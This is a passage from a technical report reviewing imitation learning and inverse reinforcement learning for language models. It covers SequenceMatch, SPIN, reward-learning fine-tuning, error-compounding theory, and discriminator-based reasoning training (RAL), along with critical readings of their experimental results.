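The loss is close to online IQ-Learn's. It uses a chi-squared divergence between the demonstrations and an even mixture of demonstrations and rollouts, so the squared penalty applies equally to both. Training starts with plain imitation, and then the weight of the imitation loss falls from 1 to 0.2 over 2,000 steps. A small network learns a correction to the logits, which helps with the offset problem described earlier.

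To reduce sampling, Cundy and Ermon keep the latest 1,000 rollouts in a buffer and use each about eight times before replacing it. The derivation allows this because the value terms can use samples from any policy. Even so, on texts of 1,024 tokens, an average training step took 5.4 times as long as in maximum-likelihood training. On short arithmetic problems, the ratio was between 1.4 and 1.8, depending on which of the two reported baseline times is used.

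The SequenceMatch experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 arithmetic problems in various number bases and tested it on 200 others. SequenceMatch beat both maximum-likelihood training and behaviour cloning, which here means imitating the noisy demonstrations with the backspace token. Without inserted noise, the gain was small because the expert demonstrations contained no backspaces. With noise, SequenceMatch reached 85–90% accuracy. A version based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence reached only 60% and had unstable gradients.

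Cundy and Ermon also gave the model four solutions that began with wrong digits. It deleted the wrong digits every time. They count three of the four final answers as correct, but only two of the printed answers are right.

Further tests covered web text, English-to-French translation and multiplication. For web text, the main score was MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human-written ones.

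| Test | Maximum likelihood | Behaviour cloning with backspace | SequenceMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, MAUVE | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 0.91 ± 0.02 |
| Web text, perplexity (lower is better) | 6.99 ± 0.02 | 7.02 ± 0.02 | 7.13 ± 0.03 |
| Translation, BLEU, 20% noise | 31 ± 2 | 34 ± 2 | 36 ± 4 |
| Multiplication, accuracy, 20% noise | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.04 |

On web text, the backspace token doesn't help much without the new loss, which makes the model slightly worse at predicting human text (hence the higher perplexity) but better at producing text that resembles it. However, unlikelihood training, an older method that penalises repetition, reached a MAUVE of 0.89, within the error bars. The translation and multiplication gains are also small compared with their uncertainty. Behaviour cloning differs from SequenceMatch in both its loss and its lack of rollouts,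 so we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the gain comes from the rollouts.

A backspace also changes what users see while the model generates an answer, so an application would have to handle text that disappears. Most work on rollouts has kept ordinary append-only generation and changed only the loss.

### Deriving the pairwise loss

Self-play methods use rollouts as examples of what not to write. Their derivation starts from IRL as a pair of nested problems, which Zeng and colleagues set out in their mathematical review. The inner problem finds the best policy for a given reward, with a penalty for leaving the starting model $\pi_0$. The outer problem chooses the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most probable:

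$$\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \pi_r = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The inner problem has a known solution,

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the maximum-entropy formula from the start of the report, weighted by the starting model.

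Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, work out the gradient of the outer problem. The logarithm of $\pi_r$ contains $r/\beta$ and $-\log Z$, and the gradient of $\log Z$ is the average gradient of $r/\beta$ over the policy's own responses. Therefore

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)] = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D},\;y'\sim\pi_r}\big[\nabla r(x,y) - \nabla r(x,y')\big].$$

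Training raises the reward of the demonstration $y$ and lowers the reward of the model's own sample $y'$. This provides a contrast between a better and a worse answer without the human labels that RLHF uses.

One can train a separate reward network this way, and Li and colleagues do so in a method they call reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT). One can also solve the formula for $\pi_r$ to get the reward:

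$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers. A single language model $\pi_\theta$ can then serve as both policy and implicit reward, and the gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D},\;y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big].$$

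Li and colleagues find it remarkable that the model's own text enters a gradient derived from demonstrations alone. However, the second term averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big] = \sum_{y'}\nabla\pi_\theta(y'\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

With fresh samples, this is therefore the SFT gradient plus noise, another case in which an unrestricted reward leads back to SFT. Li and colleagues give an example in which IRL stays closer to the starting model than SFT does, but the example limits rewards to a fixed range. The starting model gives three possible answers equal probability, and only the third appears in the data. SFT moves all the probability to the third answer, while IRL leaves some on the others. If the range is twice $\beta$, IRL gives the third answer a probability of 79%, and this approaches SFT's 100% as the range grows.

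*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) derives SFT from the same kind of objective without negative samples, so having an implicit reward does not by itself distinguish a loss from SFT. The derivation uses total variation distance as the divergence, whose convex conjugate is the identity function only for a limited range of rewards, and it omits that limit.

The practical algorithms differ from SFT because they put the comparison through a nonlinear function and reuse old samples. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, arrived at such a loss from a game between two players. They call the method SPIN. In each round, the old model $\pi_t$ writes an answer $y'$ to every prompt, and a scoring function $f$ learns to give demonstrations higher scores than these answers. The next model should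 then maximise $f$ without moving too far from $\pi_t$. This is the inner problem above, with $f$ as the reward and $\pi_t$ as the starting model, so Chen and colleagues write $f$ as $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$ and train the scorer and the next model in one step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \exp\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} + \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right)\right].$$

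This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the rollout as the rejected answer. TextGAIL trained its discriminator the same way, but SPIN needs no separate discriminator. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains without a separate reward model, applies the same formula to pairs labelled by human preference.

The loss depends only on how much the demonstration's log-probability changes relative to the rollout's. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training raises the demonstration's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rollout's by 3, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.47. The loss falls by the same amount if the demonstration's log-probability drops by 1 and the rollout's by 6, so SPIN can lower its loss while making the demonstration less likely.

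### Why the samples change only between rounds

Generating all the answers for a round at once is faster than interrupting training for every batch, and the old model's probabilities can be stored for the whole round. Li and colleagues estimate that their single-model method needs as much memory as SFT and takes as long as SFT plus generation. RFT, which has a separate reward model, takes about as long as two SFT runs plus generation.

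The zero-average result gives another reason. At the first update of a SPIN round, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_t$ and every pair has the same weight, so the average update is an SFT update scaled by $\beta/2$. The rollouts affect the average update only after $\pi_\theta$ has moved away from $\pi_t$, the model that generated them. If every round lasted a single update, SPIN would be SFT with added noise.

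However, samples that are too old reflect faults the model no longer has. Chen and colleagues found that most of the gain in the first round came in its first two passes over the data, and that training longer on the same samples never reached the second round's score. Li and colleagues prove that with $T$ rounds of $K$ updates, the smallest expected squared gradient shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{TK} + 1/T$. The second term doesn't depend on $K$, so with a single round the bound doesn't approach zero as $K$ grows.

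Chen and colleagues also prove where an ideal round ends. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model,

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

SPIN stops changing the model only when the model matches the expert, which is also where ideal SFT ends up. Whether SPIN converges there depends on $\beta$, although Chen and colleagues take this to mean that it does so naturally. A round trained to its ideal endpoint multiplies the error in the log-odds between two answers by $1 - 1/\beta$. Suppose experts say "yes" 75% of the time and the model starts at 50%. With $\beta = 2$, the model moves to 63%, then 70%, and approaches 75%. With $\beta = 0.5$, it alternates between 90% and 50%, and with a smaller $\beta$ the swings grow. Real rounds stop long before the ideal endpoint, which dampens the swings. Chen and colleagues advise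 a larger $\beta$ as the model gets close to the expert.

### What self-play achieved

Chen and colleagues started from a version of Mistral-7B already trained with SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of chat dialogues. An OpenAI model wrote these dialogues, although the researchers call the demonstrations human. They sampled 50,000 prompts, had the model answer them, and trained for two passes over the data in each of four rounds. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's answers.

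The average score on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 60.80 after one round of SPIN, 62.12 after two and 63.16 after four. The largest gains in the first round were on GSM8K (more than 10 points) and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (more than 5). On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored out of 10, the model's score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. Further SFT on the full dataset added less than one point to the average. One round of SPIN roughly matched a model trained with DPO on 62,000 preference pairs rated by GPT-4, and two rounds beat it.

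When Li and colleagues repeated SPIN from the same checkpoint with the same number of prompts, two rounds raised the score by 1.54 points from 59.48, whereas Chen and colleagues had gained 3.98. The two groups reported different starting scores for the same model, which suggests that their test settings differed, so the size of SPIN's benefit is uncertain.

They also tested whether fresher samples help. The table groups their runs by the number of passes over the data. The smaller model is Pythia-1.4B.

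| Passes over the data | Times the model generated samples | 7B model | 1.4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0 | 59.48 | 37.27 |
| 2 | 1 (SPIN, one round) | 60.32 | 37.35 |
| 2 | 5 | 60.71 | 37.36 |
| 2 | 8 | 59.85 | 37.43 |
| 4 | 2 (SPIN, two rounds) | 61.02 | 37.18 |
| 4 | 10 | 61.03 | 37.69 |
| 4 | 16 | 60.25 | 37.57 |

Li and colleagues conclude that more frequent generation improves on SPIN and recommend five rounds as the default. The 7B results hardly support this. With four passes over the data, ten sets of samples beat two by 0.01 points, and sixteen did worse than either. The 1.4B model gained at most 0.42 points over SFT, reaching 37.27, which could easily be noise.

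These tests are also poorly suited to evaluating the argument for rollouts. Five of the six are multiple-choice, and the standard software scores them by comparing the probabilities of the given options. Only GSM8K requires the model to write its own answer, so it is the only test on which the model could score higher by recovering better from its own mistakes.

Li and colleagues did evaluate RFT on written answers. They first trained Pythia-1.4B on the preferred answers from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then selected the 10,000 best answers with a public reward model and compared further SFT on these with RFT. RFT's answers scored higher on average and won more comparisons. Because the same reward model selected the data and judged the answers, this shows that RFT did better by that model's scores, and people might have judged differently.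 The reward was trained only once, on samples from the starting model, before the policy was optimised. The procedure is therefore closer to the usual RLHF, with rollouts as the rejected answers, than to GAIL's alternating rounds.

Better-tuned SFT might close part of the gap. Wang and colleagues observed that the penalty for leaving the starting model vanishes from the SFT gradient, and suggested compensating with a smaller learning rate. In one of their instruction-following tests, where DPO followed SFT, the smaller learning rate alone raised the win rate from 15.6% to 21.5%. The main comparisons by Chen and colleagues and by Li and colleagues don't include SFT tuned this way. Lowering the learning rate adds no computation per step, so SFT tuned this way would be a natural baseline for any method that uses rollouts.

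## When sampling from the model can help in theory

Rollouts have brought only modest gains in experiments so far, and they make training several times slower than SFT. The usual reason to expect more from them is that errors compound. A model trained only to continue expert text may get worse and worse as it continues its own.

### How errors add up

Suppose a model makes an error on 0.1% of tokens, independently of what came before. The chance of at least one error in 1,000 tokens is then $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. If every good token earns one point and the model recovers immediately after an error, it loses an average of one point out of 1,000. If everything from the first error onwards is worthless, it loses an average of 368. For a 100-token answer, the average losses are 0.1 and 4.9 points. An answer ten times as long therefore loses ten times as many points if the model recovers,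 but 75 times as many if it doesn't.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) bounded the damage for behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the bound as

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\lesssim\; R\,H\,\epsilon.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, $R$ is the largest possible total, $H$ is the number of tokens, and $\epsilon$ is how often the model picks a different token from the expert at demonstrated prefixes. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors. If each token can earn up to one point, $R$ equals $H$, so the possible loss grows with the square of the length. Ross and Bagnell found problems with only three states where the loss does grow this fast.

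Because $\epsilon$ covers only demonstrated prefixes, even a tiny $\epsilon$ gives no guarantee about what the model does after an error. Researchers call this mismatch between the prefixes in training and those the model generates in use "exposure bias".

*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the mismatch in reasoning models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained by SFT on solutions from a larger teacher, either Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-120b. The paper then compared the student's next-token probabilities after the teacher's text with those after its own text, and the KL divergence between the two grew as the text got longer. This shows that the student drifts, but the drift may be harmless, because two correct solutions to the same problem can also take different paths, and a model will then predict different tokens after each. Making the same comparison between pairs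 of the teacher's solutions would show how much of the drift is harmless.

### What SFT guarantees

The quadratic bound depends only on how often the model picks the wrong token. SFT instead minimises a negative log-probability, and Foster and colleagues show that this makes a large difference.

For example, suppose the expert always gives the same answer to a prompt. Until a rollout first departs from that answer, all of its prefixes are demonstrated prefixes. The probability that it never departs is therefore the product of the model's probabilities for the demonstrated tokens. This equals $e^{-\text{loss}}$, where the loss is the SFT loss summed over the response. A loss of 0.1 gives about a 90% chance of reproducing the answer, whether it has 10 tokens or 10,000. In the other 10% of cases, the model may go badly wrong, but it can't lose more than $R$.

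Length could still matter if longer answers had a higher total loss. Foster and colleagues prove that they need not. With $n$ demonstrations from such an expert, SFT satisfies

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\hat\pi$ is the trained model and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose from. (The proof counts a finite number, but the result extends to infinite families.) The length $H$ does not appear.

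The main conditions for this result are that the family $\Pi$ contains the expert, the total reward has a limit $R$ that doesn't grow with length, and the model uses the same weights at every position, as language models do. Sharing weights matters because longer demonstrations provide more examples for training them. If the error rate per token falls from 0.1% to 0.01% when answers grow from 100 to 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one error stays at 9.5%. With separate weights for each position, the factor of $H$ would return.

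Real experts vary their answers, which weakens the guarantee. The main term of the bound shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice. If each answer gets a single score between 0 and 1, the bound still doesn't depend on length. If each token gets its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $H^2$, and no imitation method can avoid this in the worst case.

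Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on four tasks. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss of reward for a simulated walker or in the Atari game BeamRider, and increased it only mildly in a car-driving task. The loss clearly rose with length in the task closest to language, which was to close a series of brackets in the right order, although the paper's introduction describes performance on this task as largely independent of length. Foster and colleagues explain that longer bracket sequences require a more complex expert, and found that the expert network's weights did get larger. This fits the theorem, because a more complex expert requires a larger family $\Pi$. But it also means that the theorem gives less reason to expect the loss to stay flat for text that gets harder as it gets longer, such as a mathematical proof.

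### Asking the expert

Foster and colleagues also prove a limit on online imitation, in which the learner generates its own text and the expert supplies the right next token at every prefix the learner reaches. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies where online imitation can't improve on SFT by more than a constant factor, even if the learner has access to the transition rule. The limit therefore also applies to online IRL, where the learner has access to the rule but can't query the expert.

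This rules out a general advantage for rollouts, but they may still help on particular problems. Foster and colleagues cite other studies in which IRL depends less on length.

If the expert is a stronger language model, a developer can query it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher computes next-token probabilities at each prefix of that response. However, the teacher may give poor guidance after a student's mistake, because its own text rarely contains such mistakes. As evidence, Wang and colleagues report in their distillation study that the teacher gives the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student does. This is weak evidence, because it holds on average for any two different models. The average log-ratio of the student's probabilities to the teacher's, over text sampled from the student, is a KL divergence and can't be negative.

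Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*. Their student agents solve maths problems with Python and answer questions with a search engine. They replay the teacher's recorded history up to some step, usually an early one, and have the student act only at that step. Compared with full on-policy distillation, in which the student acts through the whole episode, this was about as accurate on the search questions, more accurate on maths when the teacher was much stronger than the student, and at least four times as fast per rollout. Training on the student's own prefixes throughout is therefore not always best, even with a teacher available.

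Online IRL faces a harder version of this problem, because it has only a learned reward to judge flawed prefixes.

### Recovery without erasing

In the earlier calculation, the model lost one point if it could recover and 368 if it couldn't. A robot that drifts out of its lane can steer back, but text that a language model appends stays in the prefix. After writing "The sky seems", the model can't get back to "The sky is" unless it has something like a backspace token.

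Wulfmeier and colleagues built a toy problem to test how much this matters. An agent must move along a row of positions to a goal, but 10% of the time the environment carries out the action the agent did not choose, which can push it off the row. In one version the agent can get back to the row by learning the right action, and in the other it can't. The demonstrations contained no mistakes, so they included no examples of getting back. Online IQ-Learn's success rate was over 11% higher than offline IQ-Learn's when the agent could get back, but their results were within each other's confidence bounds when it couldn't.

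The IQ-Learn loss may explain this. In a state that only rollouts reach, the temporal-difference penalty pulls the logit of each sampled action towards the value of the state it leads to. An action that leads back to the row therefore gets a high logit, because the demonstrations give positions there a high value. In text, no token leads back to a demonstrated prefix, so the model has to estimate the value of the next prefix by generalising.

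However, the version without return seems to combine two obstacles. The agent can't get back to the same position, and it apparently can't reach the goal by another route either. Only the first obstacle always applies to text. A model can write "The sky seems green. No, it is blue" and still give the right answer.

Foster and colleagues define recovery in a way that allows for this. They measure how much total reward is lost if someone takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over. The expert doesn't have to return to the earlier state, so whether a later correction counts as recovery depends on the reward:

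- If the reward checks only the final answer, the corrected response loses nothing.
- If the reward measures how closely each prefix matches the expert's text, the correction comes too late, because every later prefix still contains "seems green". An ideal GAIL discriminator that scores each token in context would keep penalising the mistake.
- If experts also make and correct such mistakes in their demonstrations, the corrected response resembles expert text. SFT can then learn to correct mistakes without any rollouts.

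Self-correction could help a lot. If the model with a 0.1% error rate notices and fixes each error independently with 90% probability, the chance of an uncorrected error in 1,000 tokens falls from 63% to 9.5%.

Wang and colleagues use this idea to make training data. The student writes a solution step by step while the teacher computes the probability of each step. When a step's probability falls below a threshold, the teacher continues the solution from the last sound step. The training example keeps the student's flawed steps, then adds a transition and the teacher's correction. Fine-tuning on such examples improved average performance on reasoning tasks by about 3%. So rollouts can be useful even when the loss is ordinary SFT, but this method needs a teacher to write the corrections, and there is no teacher in IRL from demonstrations alone.

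### When the model can't represent the expert

The guarantee for SFT assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the expert, which may be false when a small model imitates a much larger one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that the error of SFT can then depend on the response length $H$ again. The paper measures error by the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole responses, which is zero when the two distributions agree. Even if the best available model has an error of $\varepsilon^2$, SFT may choose one with an error of about $\varepsilon^2 H$, up to a fixed maximum.

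For example, suppose the expert has one answer to each prompt and training can produce only two models. Model A copies the expert perfectly on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% it gives each demonstrated token a probability of 0.01. Model B gives every demonstrated token a probability of 0.98 on all prompts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT loss, 100-token answers | 4.61 | 2.02 |
| Answers that differ from the expert's, 10 tokens | 1% | 18% |
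| Answers that differ from the expert's, 100 tokens | 1% | 87% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, 100-token answers | 0.007 | 0.49 |

SFT chooses model B, although A is far better in use. The SFT loss has no upper limit, so the few prompts that A can't handle outweigh all the others. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed 0.69, and by this measure A is much better. Ideal GAIL minimises this divergence, so it would choose A. A good discriminator could recognise 87% of B's answers as the model's, but only 1% of A's.

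This is a genuine reason to prefer a loss like GAIL's. But it doesn't prove that rollouts are necessary, because Rohatgi and colleagues remove the dependence on length with an entirely offline method. Their method compares each candidate model $\pi$ with a rival $\pi'$ on every demonstration, using

$$\tau = \frac{\sqrt{\pi'(y\mid x)} - \sqrt{\pi(y\mid x)}}{\sqrt{\pi'(y\mid x)} + \sqrt{\pi(y\mid x)}}.$$

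This number always lies between −1 and 1, so no single demonstration can dominate. The method adds up these numbers for each rival and picks the candidate that does best against its strongest rival. In the example with 100-token answers, A scores about −0.47 against B on ordinary prompts and 1 on the difficult ones. The average is −0.45, so A wins. With enough data, the chosen model's error is within a constant factor of the best possible, however long the answers are.

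The method is impractical for language models because it requires a difficult search over pairs of candidates. Theory suggests that rollouts can't provide the same benefit efficiently either. For a simplified kind of language model with fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to something as small as $\log H$, assuming a standard conjecture from cryptography. Sampling from these models is efficient, so the same limit applies to efficient methods that use rollouts. A factor such as $\sqrt{H}$ remains possible, and would be a large improvement on $H$ for long answers.

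Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any method that fits each position with its own loss, including some that query the expert online, can have an error larger than the best model's by a factor of $H$. This second result may matter less in practice. In the example used to prove it, the best model's error is only $2^{-H}$, so a hundredfold increase would be negligible for a 100-token answer.

### When the reward is simpler than the policy

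Rollouts might also help when the model can represent the expert but has too few demonstrations to learn the expert's policy directly. This is puzzling at first, because a rollout comes from the model and so contains no new information about the expert. (Agents that use tools are a partial exception, because their rollouts include search results or program output, which can provide new information about the environment.)

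Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues study this puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), mainly for preference data. They compare training the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, as DPO does, with using the same pairs for RLHF with a separate reward model. They call the first method offline and the second online.

They prove that both ways give the same policy if the possible rewards are exactly the log-probabilities of the possible policies:

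$$\mathcal{R} = \Big\{\, r_\pi(x,y) = \sum_t \log\pi(y_t\mid s_t) \;:\; \pi \in \Pi \,\Big\}.$$

If the reward model that best fits the data is $r_\pi$, reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus of weight 1 returns $\pi$, as direct training would. The proof assumes that both kinds of training find the exact optimum and that there is no penalty for moving away from a starting model. A second theorem adds this penalty and shows that RLHF then matches DPO if the policy family contains the ideal solutions.

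Experiments in a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* contradict this equivalence. They used Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize online posts. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy, with only one extra layer, and trained on the same preference pairs. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest formed a new pair. All runs used the DPO loss with the same settings, so only the training pairs differed. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model's summary to one written by a person, averaged over three seeds.

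| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training from the SFT checkpoint beat offline DPO by about six points on both models, with the same number of training steps and no new human data. Two passes of offline DPO still did worse than online DPO on the smaller model, so extra training doesn't explain the gap.

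Swamy and colleagues suggest that a good reward can be simpler than a good policy. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is much easier than solving one. A simple reward takes less data to learn, and it limits the reinforcement learning search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. In the bound for SFT, the number of demonstrations required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the same scaling roughly holds here, choosing among 16 possible rewards would take about a fifth as much data as choosing among a million possible policies.

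The win rates show a gap, but they don't show that simple rewards cause it. Swamy and colleagues also report evidence against several rival explanations, such as that online training merely keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They accept that they can't conclusively rule these out, and favour their own hypothesis because they found the least evidence against it.

Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which sampling from the model provably helps. The expert's behaviour is very complex, but the value of each action is simple. A learner that is given the expert's values at the states the learner itself visits needs only a few episodes, however complex the expert is. If it gets no values, or gets them only at the demonstrated states, it needs more data as the expert's complexity grows. This supports the general idea that sampling can help, but demonstrations don't come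 with the expert's values.

The experiments above used preferences, so applying the hypothesis to demonstrations is an inference. Swamy and colleagues say that similar arguments hold for SFT, but their main result about demonstrations is that fresh rollouts leave the average SFT update unchanged when the loss is linear, as derived earlier for self-play.

The reward model has to learn different things from preference pairs and from demonstrations. In a preference pair, a person has indicated which answer is better. A discriminator can use any difference between a demonstration and a rollout, and its ideal score, the log-ratio described earlier, reflects every detail of the expert's style. That ratio may be as complex as the expert's policy, and a simple rule such as "the final answer is correct" would explain only part of it.

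IRL can therefore benefit from a simple reward only if the discriminator does not learn all these details. Developers could prevent this by restricting the discriminator or by starting from a model that can already judge answers. TextGAIL gives some support for the second approach, since its discriminator could recognise sensible story endings only if it had been pretrained. Much of the knowledge needed to judge answers may have to come from pretraining, with the demonstrations showing which parts matter for the task.

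## Learning to reason from reference answers alone

Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning before giving a final answer, but demonstrations often contain only the answer. A published grant abstract, for example, doesn't include the drafts and discarded ideas that led to it.

Suppose the prompt asks for 1,234 × 5,678 and the demonstration is "7,006,652". SFT raises the probability of writing "7" straight after the question, then "0", and so on, which trains the model to multiply without writing out intermediate steps. Learning useful reasoning from this demonstration requires rollouts, in which the model generates its own reasoning, and a test of whether that reasoning leads to a good answer.

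### Rewarding reasoning through its answer

Write $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the final answer. The probability of the reference answer $y^*$ adds up every piece of reasoning that could lead to it:

$$\pi(y^*\mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z, y^*\mid x).$$

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, point out that this sum is impractical to compute because there are far too many possible reasoning texts. Rollouts can still provide an estimate of its gradient:

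$$\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x) = \frac{1}{\pi(y^*\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\,\nabla\log\pi(z,y\mid x)\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}$ is 1 when a rollout ends in the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training generates rollouts and raises the probability of both the reasoning and the answer in those that match. In the self-play methods, the demonstrations alone supplied the SFT gradient, and fresh rollouts only added noise to it. When the reasoning is hidden, the demonstrations alone no longer supply that gradient, so even maximum-likelihood training needs rollouts.

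The average in this formula is also the gradient used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program called a verifier checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RLVR as reinforcing any reasoning that yields a correct answer. The formula differs from the RLVR gradient only by the factor $1/\pi(y^*\mid x)$, which gives more weight to problems that the model rarely solves.

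If every prompt has one short correct answer, comparing strings with the reference is therefore already a verifier, and a discriminator is unnecessary. But no rollout will reproduce a 300-word abstract word for word, so an exact-match reward would always be zero. Online IRL replaces the exact match with a learned reward $r(x,y)$:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x) + \nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big].$$

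The reward depends only on the answer, but the update changes the probability of the whole rollout. A discriminator suits this setting because its ideal score depends on the ratio of $\pi_E(y\mid x)$ to $\pi(y\mid x)$, which it can estimate from samples without computing the sum over $z$.

### Reinforced Adversarial Learning

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, a preprint by Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), applies the GAIL loop to this problem in a method called Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). The generator and discriminator are separate Qwen3 models. The discriminator receives the prompt and one final answer, without the reasoning, and outputs one of two labels. The generator's reward is $D(x,y)$, the probability the discriminator gives to the label "reference". Rollouts in the wrong format receive zero reward and are left out of the discriminator's training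 data, because stray reasoning in an answer would make it trivial to identify as generated.

The generator learns by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the group-based policy gradient described earlier. GRPO gives each rollout a weight $A_i$, the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeds the average for its prompt, and applies it to both the reasoning and the answer. Like PPO, GRPO also limits the size of each update, and RAL adds a KL penalty to keep the generator close to the starting model. The table shows $A_i$ for four rollouts with made-up discriminator scores.

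| Answer to 1,234 × 5,678 | $D$ | Weight with discriminator | Weight with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,006,652 (correct) | 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| 7,006,552 | 0.3 | 0.12 | −0.58 |
| 7,106,652 | 0.2 | −0.35 | −0.58 |
| (wrong format) | 0 | −1.27 | −0.58 |

Here the discriminator slightly reinforces a wrong answer, which a verifier would never do. But if the first rollout had also been wrong, the verifier would have given all four rollouts a weight of zero, while the discriminator could still have ranked them.

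Bou and colleagues chose $D$ over its logit because training was more stable. They also cite a theoretical argument from *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a method that combines a discriminator with a verifier. With an ideal discriminator, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[D^*] = \frac12 - \frac14\sum_y \frac{(\pi_E - \pi)^2}{\pi_E + \pi},$$

which is highest when the model's answers match the expert's. A policy-gradient step holds the discriminator fixed, however. Working out the gradient on that assumption shows that the step lowers a slightly different quantity, the KL divergence from the expert's distribution to the midpoint of the two. This divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, so a few answers that the model can't reproduce have limited influence.

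An update gate keeps the discriminator from becoming too strong for the policy. The gate skips discriminator updates when the running average of the discriminator's accuracy exceeds 90% for multiplication or 75% for the other tasks. After 20 or 50 skips in a row, it allows an update anyway. Without the gate, the discriminator could score every rollout near zero, and GRPO would magnify meaningless differences between the scores.

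For their hardest task, writing grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues added two more devices. A replay buffer mixes 512 older generated abstracts into each discriminator update alongside 1,024 current ones, with a reference for each. The ideal score then becomes

$$D^* = \frac{\pi_E}{\pi_E + \frac23\pi + \frac13\pi_{\text{old}}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the average of recent generators. A trick that the generator has abandoned still lowers the score, which discourages it from cycling through the same few tricks. Rewards also come from a slowly changing copy of the discriminator. At each update, the copy's weights move 0.5% of the way towards those of the trained discriminator, so covering half the distance takes about 140 updates.

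### Results on tasks with checkable answers

Bou and colleagues tested RAL on three tasks with verifiers, which they used only for evaluation. The generator had to multiply four-digit numbers, write a Python expression that combines three or four given numbers into a target (Countdown-Code), or convert SMILES, a text notation for molecules, into a molecular formula.

| Task | Generator | SFT | RLVR | RAL, discriminator of equal size | RAL, best discriminator |
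|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6B | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% (4B) |
| Countdown-Code | 1.7B | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% (32B) |
| SMILES to formula | 8B | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% (32B) |

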